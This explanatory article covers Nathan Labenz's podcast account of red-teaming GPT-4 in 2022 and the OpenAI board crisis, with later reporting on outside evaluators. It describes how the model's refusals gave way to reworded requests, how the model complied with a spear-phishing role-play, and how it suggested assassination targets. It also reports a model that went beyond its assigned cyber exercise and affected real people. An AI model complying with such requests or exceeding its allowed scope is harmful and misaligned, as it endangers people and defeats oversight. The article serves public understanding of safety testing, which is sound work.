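# Nathan Labenz's two 80,000 Hours interviews on testing GPT-4 and the OpenAI board crisis

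## The two episodes, the speakers and the events behind them

Nathan Labenz is an entrepreneur and podcast host who spent two months of 2022 testing GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text), before OpenAI released it. He discussed that work with Rob Wiblin on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in late November 2023. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within five days, almost without explanation. Labenz thought that what he had seen as a tester, before OpenAI removed him from the testing programme, might help explain these events. The conversation came out in two parts, episode 176 on 22 December 2023 and episode 177 on 24 January 2024. Much of it is about whether AI developers are learning to limit what their systems do as fast as they are making them more capable.

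### The speakers

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard, started several technology businesses and settled on Waymark, whose software turns a written request into a video advertisement. He was its chief executive until 2022, when he stepped down to lead its AI research and development. In the episode 176 transcript from 80,000 Hours, he says he had followed AI for about fifteen years and was among the first readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early online essays. He saw advanced AI, like an asteroid strike, as improbable but something somebody should watch for. Through the 2010s he kept trying AI tools for Waymark's customers, small businesses that struggle to write their own advertising, but none worked well enough to use.

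GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, changed his mind. By late 2021 Waymark had fine-tuned an OpenAI model, training it further on Waymark's own examples, and it could write a passable first draft of a script. Labenz then dropped nearly everything else at the company. At one point he cancelled board meetings and invited the directors to his introductory AI course instead, and one of them came.

In 2023 he and Erik Torenberg began co-hosting The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast of interviews with AI researchers and founders. Labenz was still presenting under that name in September 2026 (The Cognitive Revolution, *AI:AM Highlights*, 2026). He calls himself an AI scout, someone who tries to find out accurately what current AI can and cannot do. He argues that the role is needed because the field has become too large for any one person to follow. He thought he had been able to follow AI without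 a major blind spot until early 2023. Then the monthly number of research papers nearly doubled in a year, and he started to wonder whether the job needed an organisation.

Wiblin was head of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that might help with the world's most pressing problems. In June 2026 Play Podcasts still listed him as one of the show's three hosts.

Both men had ties to people in the story. Waymark was a paying customer of OpenAI, which featured it on its website, and Labenz said his team was proud of that. He also admitted that he had kept quiet about one weakness in GPT-4, partly because he did not want to spoil the relationship. A customer has more reason to soften a complaint than to invent one, so his praise of OpenAI is probably less reliable than his criticism. But he also had a podcast, and an inside story could attract listeners that week,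 so his criticism may have been influenced too.

Wiblin had connections to two of the directors who had dismissed Altman. He had interviewed Helen Toner in 2019, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity under which 80,000 Hours operated legally and financially (its fiscal sponsor). Wiblin disclosed both connections on air and said that neither had given him private knowledge of what happened.

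### How the episodes were made

Labenz first told his story to Torenberg on their own show, The Cognitive Revolution. According to the programme notes, they recorded the episode at noon Pacific time on 21 November 2023, roughly eleven hours before news broke that Altman was coming back. Labenz wondered aloud whether OpenAI's staff would all have moved to Microsoft by the time anyone heard him. The episode came out on 22 November.

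Wiblin heard the earlier recording, invited Labenz on, and interviewed him on 27 November, with more recording planned for the next day. He considered covering the same ground again but decided the original was too good to redo, so episode 176 includes 63 minutes of it, starting about a quarter of an hour in. In that part, Labenz describes the GPT-4 testing to his own co-host, almost without interruption, and Wiblin's questions begin only afterwards, which limits how far the account can be relied on. Wiblin added his introduction in December, after further reporting on the board had appeared, and warned listeners that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with that reporting.

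Episode 176 runs for about three and three-quarter hours. After the excerpt, the two men discuss what OpenAI had done well, its focus on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether it should have released GPT-4, the board's silence, and Meta's policy of giving its models away. AGI has no settled meaning, but Labenz says OpenAI defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work better than most humans. He later reran the whole episode on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, under the title *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, so his regular listeners heard the same hour of narrative twice.

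Episode 177 lasts 2 hours 47 minutes, according to Metacast's *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs* (2024). It opens by surveying what AI could do at the time in medicine, scientific research, driving and robotics. It then covers the online quarrel between people worried about AI and people who want it built faster, followed by the use of AI by governments and armies.

Many of those who favour moving faster in that dispute use the label e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. Wiblin noticed afterwards that he and Labenz had never explained the term, so he defined it in his introduction, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript of episode 177. He said that e/acc is, depending on whom you ask, a joke that spread on Twitter, an attitude in favour of developing and distributing technology quickly so that people benefit sooner, or a view that welcomes AI replacing human beings because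 AI will be better than they are. Someone can hold the second view and find the third appalling, so it is hard to know what a person who uses the label believes.

### How a model learns to answer, and what a red team does

A language model fresh from its first round of training is good at continuing a piece of text, and that does not make it good at doing what a user asks. Developers close much of the gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method has three steps, which the developer repeats many times:

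1. The model answers a request, often in several different ways.
2. People rate the answers.
3. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that people rated highly.

(Because nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and let it do most of the scoring.)

What the model learns then depends on what the raters reward, because training only raises the average score of its answers. If they score only how well an answer satisfies the request, refusing to help with a murder scores as badly as refusing to give a recipe, so the model learns to comply with both requests. It learns to treat good and bad requests differently only if somebody puts that distinction into the ratings.

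A model trained in this way is a helpful-only model. Labenz tested one, which OpenAI later called GPT-4 Early in its technical report on GPT-4. He summarized that a helpful-only model will try to do anything at all, and that making it harmless is separate engineering work that the developer doesn't need to do to get the model's full power. I find this the most useful idea in the two episodes for a newcomer, because the public almost never uses a helpful-only model. OpenAI added the refusals that ChatGPT users run into.

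To add them, the developer has to teach the model which requests to refuse, and the model will make mistakes both ways, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Labenz's example of excessive caution was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. By his account, someone asked it where to get a Coke and it replied that it could not help with drugs.

A red team is a group of people whom a developer asks to test a system for failures and dangers before release. The members get early access, write requests that a careless or malicious user might write, and report the system's responses. When the developer supplies a changed version, they test it again. The company, not the team, normally decides what to fix and when to release the system.

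A helpful-only model shows testers what the system can do without trained refusals, which Labenz calls its capabilities. To test what he calls controls, they use a version trained to refuse and check how well the refusals hold up, for instance whether a model that rejects a blunt question will answer it when it is slightly reworded. OpenAI gave Labenz both kinds of model, first GPT-4 Early and later a "Safety" edition that the company told testers should refuse unsafe requests.

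### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. To fund its expensive research, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that could take investors' money. The subsidiary's profits were capped, which Fortune (2023) called unusual. Microsoft invested billions of dollars and held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board kept control. Its duty was to the mission, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still controls the business, but the for-profit became a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit) with ordinary shares in a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025.

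Six people sat on the board at the start of 17 November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority of the board, in this case four directors, remove any director without warning, so the independent directors needed at least one insider's vote to remove Altman.

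The events ran as follows, with times in California where the date depends on it.

- Friday 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave both his post and the board, which said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The announcement had Brockman giving up the chair and keeping his job, but he resigned within hours.
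- Sunday 19 November: The board chose a different interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Most of the world learned of it on the Monday, the day given in DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023).
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Some 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, still a member of that board, was one of them.
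- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. The report by Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, carries a time of 1:51 on Wednesday morning in New York, which was 10:51 on Tuesday night in San Francisco. This is why some accounts date the return to the 21st and others to the 22nd.

The deal set up a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. D'Angelo was the only director to stay on. Altman did not regain his seat at this stage.

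When Wiblin and Labenz spoke on 27 November, Altman's return was agreed but not yet formal. It became official two days later, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. In their messages to staff that day (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*), Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would go back to her old job and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and they promised an independent review of what had happened. By 8 December the board had picked two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the review, and they were still working on it when both episodes appeared.

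## Testing GPT-4 in 2022 and being removed from the programme

Labenz first got access to GPT-4 as an OpenAI customer. He estimates that OpenAI took in only $25 to $30 million in 2022, so a small company with a record of useful feedback, like Waymark, could get into the first preview of a new model. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, the email came at midnight, when he was already in bed, and he immediately decided to spend the next couple of hours trying the model. Within days he was using it instead of Google. Soon he preferred consulting it to making an appointment with a doctor or lawyer, though he remained sceptical of its answers.

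OpenAI then interviewed him, much as a software company interviews a customer, asking whether the model could be useful in knowledge work and how it might fit into his day. He thought the questions were far too modest and replied that he already preferred the model to going to the doctor. The employee explained that OpenAI had made many models, and that people had not always seen as much in them as the company did. Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

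### Two months on the red team

Labenz gave up his other work and tested GPT-4 for two months. For a while, he wrote about half of all the posts in the channel. He concluded that the model beat the average human at most tasks and came close to experts in routine professional work, where an accepted best practice exists. He thought it could automate a great deal but could not advance science, as he had not seen it make any discoveries.

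The red team disappointed Labenz. It was small, and most members did little. He looked them up on LinkedIn and found people with real accomplishments, but few seemed to know how to use a language model. That was a serious handicap in 2022, because a model often gave its best answer only to a carefully written prompt, and an unpractised tester could easily miss an ability. One member reported no improvement over GPT-3, but Labenz was sure that the tester had prompted the model in the wrong way. He posted better versions of such prompts himself, since OpenAI's staff offered little coaching.

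OpenAI also told the testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models by score. Labenz found this odd and partly got around the ban by typing in benchmark questions one at a time. He gives no reason for the ban, but OpenAI may have wanted secrecy, since scores are easy to pass on and competitors could have learned a good deal from them about an unannounced model.

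Labenz asked GPT-4 Early for the kinds of things a public product should not produce, such as racist and sexual material, and it produced all of them without refusing. In one role-play he posed as someone desperate to slow AI down and pushed the model to be more radical. After a few rounds it proposed assassinations, naming real people as targets and giving reasons for each.

Labenz asked the OpenAI staff whether they meant to release the model in this state, and they said no. He asked for a timeline, and they said there was none. When he asked how well controlled the model had to be before launch, they said they could not share that. The answers did not alarm him much about GPT-4, because he judged that even without refusals it was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about its successor, since OpenAI seemed to produce a new model about every 18 months. The staff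 told him they had a plan for that too but could not describe it.

The testers then received the Safety edition, one of three or four versions they saw in the two months. It refused a blunt request for help with mass killing but complied when Labenz made a trivial change to the request. Every simple variation he tried also worked within minutes. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the failure and asked whether he was really using the new version. He sent them many screenshots.

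This exchange shook his confidence more than the failures did. Red teams are meant to find early safeguards that break easily, but a company that can't reproduce such a failure may not understand its own safeguard. The staff may also have just tried a different wording.

### The board member and the dismissal

Labenz told the staff that he felt obliged to take his concerns to someone above them. By his account, they neither forbade it nor suggested whom to approach. He consulted a few friends who knew the field well and whom he expected to know of any reassuring plans, but they had heard only rumours about the model. Nearly all advised him to speak to an OpenAI board member and go no further for now, and they arranged an introduction.

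Labenz expected to talk with the board member almost as an equal about the new model. He says the board member had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had never used it. The board member felt confident of getting access if they wanted it. Labenz urged the board member to try the model and to find out whether OpenAI's ability to control its systems was keeping up with their power. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

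Soon afterwards, the people running the red team asked him to join a video call. They told him they were ending his part in the programme because they had heard he had been talking to people, which they said was not appropriate. The board member then wrote that the team had described him as guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would be handled internally from then on.

Labenz later worked out that another tester had reported him. He believes this person feared that if word spread at all that such powerful systems were possible, the race to build them would speed up. Labenz does not share that view, but if he is right about the motive, the tester was also acting out of concern about safety.

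OpenAI had a case for removing Labenz, because by his own account he had described an unannounced product to outsiders, some of them influential in the field. Most companies would end a tester's access for that, even if all his technical complaints were correct. He responds that he had not gone to the press or posted anything online, and that OpenAI had given him no other way to find out whether his worry was justified. OpenAI's case and his defence can both be valid. He had to go through outsiders to reach the board, because the programme gave testers who distrusted the people running it no way to do so.

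There seems to be no public reply from OpenAI or from the board member, whom Labenz does not name, so he is the only source for the meeting and his dismissal. He told the story a year later, and he admits that he has recalled the board member's words so often that his memory of them may be corrupted. His written version, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, adds no other witness. Its subtitle overstates his spoken account by saying that "the board" had not tried GPT-4, when that account covers only one director. Helen Toner later accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, as Entrepreneur reported. Her accusation is consistent with a poorly informed board but does not confirm this meeting.

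### Why he came to trust OpenAI, and what still troubled him

After the dismissal, Labenz decided to wait, since he could always tell the story later and thought he had at least got his point across to the director. OpenAI's staff had told him that he was seeing an early stage of the work, when they were still trying out safeguards of different strengths, but he had not known how far to believe them.

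Labenz changed his mind when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. He spent the first day running his old red-team requests through it. Users soon found many ways round its refusals, but this now took some creativity, and the safeguards were far better than those of the Safety edition. He took the launch as a sign that OpenAI was deliberately trying out its safeguards on a weaker model first. He saw the same caution in August 2023, when OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 before GPT-4.

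Labenz wrote to congratulate the team, and later to warn it that showing testers such alarming behaviour while telling them nothing could radicalise some of them. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. He thinks the conversation improved after OpenAI removed him, because the staff could see that he was not after fame. He also learned that Microsoft had whole teams studying GPT-4, which he had not been able to see as a tester. That discovery and the public safety commitments OpenAI made in 2023 persuaded him that OpenAI's effort was serious and not negligent, though perhaps still not adequate.

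OpenAI may have launched the weaker model first out of caution, as Labenz inferred, or because GPT-4 was not yet ready to sell. The order of release is therefore weaker evidence than his repeat of the old tests, since he knew exactly how the earlier model had responded to those. Still, better refusals in GPT-3.5 did not guarantee better refusals in GPT-4.

In one of his red-teaming tests, Labenz told GPT-4 to play a criminal who wins a stranger's trust in conversation and extracts a piece of personal information. This was a test of spear phishing, an attack aimed at a chosen person. He made the criminal purpose as obvious as he could, so that any working safeguard should have blocked it, and submitted the example to OpenAI in the required format. GPT-4 still complied when it launched in March 2023, and again after the June update. Labenz wrote to OpenAI both times, and it thanked him. GPT-4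 Turbo, released that November, refused the blatant version but complied when he described the same task in neutral language.

Labenz concluded that OpenAI had never turned his report into a test that each new version had to pass. He also asked whether the company could detect large-scale phishing, and got no answer. OpenAI had already written in March 2023 that it had trained classifiers, programs that sort text by type, for new kinds of risk and built them into its monitoring. Labenz had seen signs that there was little such monitoring, but he had not tested this by attempting phishing in bulk.

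### What OpenAI's own documents confirm

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, includes a system card describing the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. According to the report, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month and gave them both GPT-4 Early and later versions with unfinished safeguards. This matches Labenz's account of what he received and when.

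OpenAI says that it worked with more than 50 experts, which is harder to square with a "small" effort. But the Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent only 10 to 40 hours testing over several months, and that most of those it interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. If that range held for 50 people, the total was between 500 and 2,000 hours. Two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, so a single obsessive tester could have done a sizeable share of the total, and it isn't surprising that Labenz's colleagues seemed disengaged. Labenz was not alone in his unease, as the testers who spoke to the newspaper shared a concern about how fast language models were advancing.

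In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and that the testing was not a comprehensive evaluation. It called the launch version significantly safer than GPT-4 Early, but its introduction to the card said that the safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". The phishing result is consistent with these statements, because a model can refuse far more often than its predecessor and still fail a particular test that someone has reported repeatedly.

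### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI soon recruited more widely. For GPT-4o in 2024, it used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries and showed them versions from several stages of training, according to its *GPT-4o system card*. The larger change has been the rise of organisations that examine a developer's reasoning about risk as well as its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the main example. When it assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that those answers raised its confidence in the results. Labenz had asked for much less and was told it was outside the programme's scope.

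Tests before release can still come with tight restrictions. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. But METR could read the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. OpenAI had forbidden its testers to make that kind of measurement.

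METR's review of October 2026 shows how far an outsider can now go in contradicting a company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

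The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's reviewers agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples of worrying behaviour had also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. Labenz had asked OpenAI much the same question about controls in 2022. METR could publish an answer because Anthropic let it see the evidence and then chose not to use its veto.

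Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, because it could not make all its safety information public without helping malicious users or competitors. According to 春夏冬, the team has six members, who may see nearly everything except customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR may then tell the public how much access it had. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels see only what the company selects and need its approval to publish, which is fairly close to Labenz's position.

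A developer's right to remove information can keep important evidence from the public. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. The tester who reported Labenz seems to have had a similar fear. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgements whose grounds the public cannot inspect, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's reputation is a poor substitute for published evidence when experts disagree about how to interpret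 that evidence.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. The institute examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off, and in August 2026 it published what went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond its assigned exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Labenz had also seen a model without safeguards in 2022, but he kept the fuller story to himself for a year.

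These arrangements protect institutions that have contracts, but an individual who raises an alarm has less protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. This would help people who test public products without an invitation, but it is unclear whether it would have kept Labenz in a private programme. OpenAI did not sue him or cut off Waymark.

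California went further for employees with SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in September 2025. It forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share them with their directors at least quarterly, so a board would have less excuse for not knowing about them. But Labenz was an outside tester, not an employee. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Labenz had judged GPT-4 too weak to cause harm on that scale, and his warning was about a model that did not yet exist.

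## Labenz's explanation of Altman's dismissal, and what came out later

Labenz did not believe that his complaint in 2022 had caused Altman's dismissal a year later. He thought it had "planted a seed" at most. But he reasoned that if one director had known so little about GPT-4, management had probably left the board uninformed at other times too, and he based his explanation of the dismissal on this. He had seen only one small part of what he described and was guessing at the rest.

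### What he saw and what he guessed

The board's complaint that Altman had not been consistently candid reminded Labenz of the director who had never used GPT-4. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says he is very confident that the director would have tried the model if anyone had conveyed how much it mattered. The meeting is the only part of his explanation that he witnessed, and it supports less than he concluded from it. He did not hear what Altman had told the board, and a director who felt sure of getting access could have asked for it.

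Labenz supposed that two or three directors had noticed several incidents like this, in which Altman played something down or let them believe something slightly untrue, probably without telling a provable lie. If they thought their main duty was to decide whom to trust with AGI, losing confidence in him was reason enough to act. Altman's public manner may not have helped. He had joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, which Labenz found funny but thought a director might not.

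The three independent directors needed one insider's vote to break a three-to-three split. Labenz supposed that they got it when Sutskever changed his mind, making it four to two. He guessed that the others acted at once in case Sutskever changed his mind again, which would explain the hurried announcement.

Labenz had less evidence for why Sutskever had turned against Altman. According to press reports, some researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*. People speculated that it combined a language model with a search through possible lines of reasoning. Altman had also said in public that OpenAI had recently pushed back "the veil of ignorance". Labenz thought a real advance had probably alarmed Sutskever, though he warned that he was speculating.

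None of this explained why the board kept quiet, which baffled both men. Labenz passed on three possible reasons:

- The directors' lawyers may have told them to say nothing. Yudkowsky had suggested this, and thought people in that position should ask what the worst result of speaking would be, not whether they may speak.
- Their case may have been an overall judgement that looked weak once they put any single piece of it into words. Labenz credited this idea to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.
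- They may have feared drawing attention to a breakthrough.

Labenz thought the board should have tried to make its case anyway. If it had hoped to keep a breakthrough quiet, it had failed, since people were talking about little except Q*.

In his introduction, recorded in December, Wiblin told listeners that nearly everyone involved had denied that the conflict was about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy. He still thought it plausible that the directors had doubted whether OpenAI's leaders treated their work with enough seriousness or integrity, which is close to Labenz's guess.

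### What the later evidence supports

OpenAI announced the conclusions of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

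The review supports Labenz's central guess and Wiblin's caveat, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI never published a full report. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote about the affair in the New Yorker, and Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes their article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

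Toner and McCauley gave their account in May 2024. Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also repeated her charge that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. In the Economist, she and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had described to the board a "toxic culture of lying". ChatGPT came out within weeks of Labenz's meeting with the director, so if Toner is right, Labenz had seen one example of a wider failure to keep the board informed.

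The New Yorker reported an even closer parallel. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Labenz had guessed that there must have been more than one incident of this kind.

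The most detailed evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its turn to profit. Musk co-founded the company and put $38 million into it in its early years. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wanted them to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

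At the trial in 2026, Toner similarly testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Farrow and Marantz also found no single decisive piece of evidence in Sutskever's documents, only an accumulation of small alleged deceptions. Labenz had described the case in almost the same terms in November 2023, although, unlike Sutskever, he doubted that it involved outright lies.

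Labenz was right about the votes but wrong that Sutskever had suddenly turned against Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That moment came when several directors left in quick succession. The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, so a majority took four votes instead of five. At the trial, Sutskever added that he had discussed removal with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

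Q* therefore explains very little, since a discovery in the autumn of 2023 can't have caused doubts that were already a year old, though it could have added to them. That week, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about a breakthrough. The research was real, however. According to later press accounts, the project was renamed Strawberry, and OpenAI released it in September 2024 as o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

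Labenz was closer when he wondered whether GPT-4 Turbo was connected with the quarrel, because OpenAI had presented it at a scheduled event before it was finished. In a section of the memo about Turbo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about putting the model before the deployment safety board, which reviewed releases. The evidence against Altman therefore involved a safety procedure, but as an example of alleged dishonesty. This gives some support both to Labenz and to the people who denied a quarrel over safety.

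Labenz also guessed correctly why Sutskever changed sides after the dismissal. He said that if everybody moved to Microsoft, Sutskever would have gained nothing for safety and lost his influence. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

Of the three reasons for the board's silence, the second now looks the strongest, since the case did consist of many small items. The directors also had a motive that Labenz did not consider. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that they felt unable to reveal her part in it. They were protecting her as a source even though she was by then backing the staff who wanted Altman back.

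### How Altman's side answers

Altman's defenders dispute both the accusations and the way the directors tested them. Taylor and Summers replied to the former directors in the Economist that WilmerHale had already examined these issues. They added that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which makes the failure to tell the board about it look less serious. Altman has apologised for one thing, saying in March 2024 that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation with more grace. He did not name Toner, but she had published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her from the board.

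Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for much of the memo and had not checked her accounts with the people concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He called the process rushed and the directors inexperienced. These are serious faults in a case for dismissal. But he did not withdraw the accusation, and he had little to gain by repeating it, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

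On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* noted that several witnesses had called Altman untruthful. Because the ruling was about a deadline, it did not settle whether they or Musk were right.

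### The "game board" and the Superalignment promise

Labenz's judgement of OpenAI as a company has held up less well than his account of the dismissal. In August 2023 he wrote to Wiblin that he could hardly imagine a much better "game board" for the arrival of human-level AI, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all took the dangers seriously. He could easily imagine an industry run by people who denied the dangers. He thought Meta came closest to this, because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, expected superhuman AI to stay safely under control.

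Labenz especially praised Altman for asking for regulation of only the most powerful models, and for refusing to argue that America must race because China will. The New Yorker's reporting complicates both compliments. According to thezvi, it describes OpenAI quietly lobbying against bills that resembled Altman's public proposals. It also reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. He promised evidence to one official but never sent it. Altman says he does not recall putting it exactly that way. Labenz was judging Altman's public statements from 2023 and could not have known about private meetings six years earlier.

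Labenz's best evidence that OpenAI was serious about safety was the Superalignment team. OpenAI set it up in July 2023, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Labenz valued this at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundred million, and liked that outsiders could hold OpenAI to a specific figure.

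Neither outsiders nor the team could check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether the company could leave most of it until the fourth year.

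Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and the company kept adding more. Spread evenly, the promised share also came to only 5% a year. But when Leike complained to Murati, she told him, by the New Yorker's account, that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the shortfall was more than a misunderstanding about how to calculate the share.

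Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Altman and Brockman said they wanted closer testing of models under development. Merging safety researchers into the wider research arm can be sensible, but OpenAI could have done so and still provided the computing power it had promised.

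### The pursuit of AGI

Even when he trusted OpenAI most, Labenz had one large objection. The company had recently made "AGI focus" the first of its core values and declared everything else out of scope. Labenz thought a company should keep asking whether it wants to build something more capable than people at everything, especially when its methods of control are improving more slowly than its models. He thought employees would be less likely to ask once the goal was a core value. Altman had spoken of the most direct path to AGI, but Labenz doubted it was the best one and compared taking it to marrying the first person you date.

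His alternative was to make AI systems safe by keeping them narrow. A company might sell twenty assistants, each excellent at one kind of work and poor at the rest, so that none could outdo people at everything. He took the idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, and admitted users would lose the convenience of one model that answers any question. Wiblin agreed this could gain a few years but didn't think it could last, because somebody else would eventually build the general system. He also thought giving up AGI forever would mean losing an enormous potential good.

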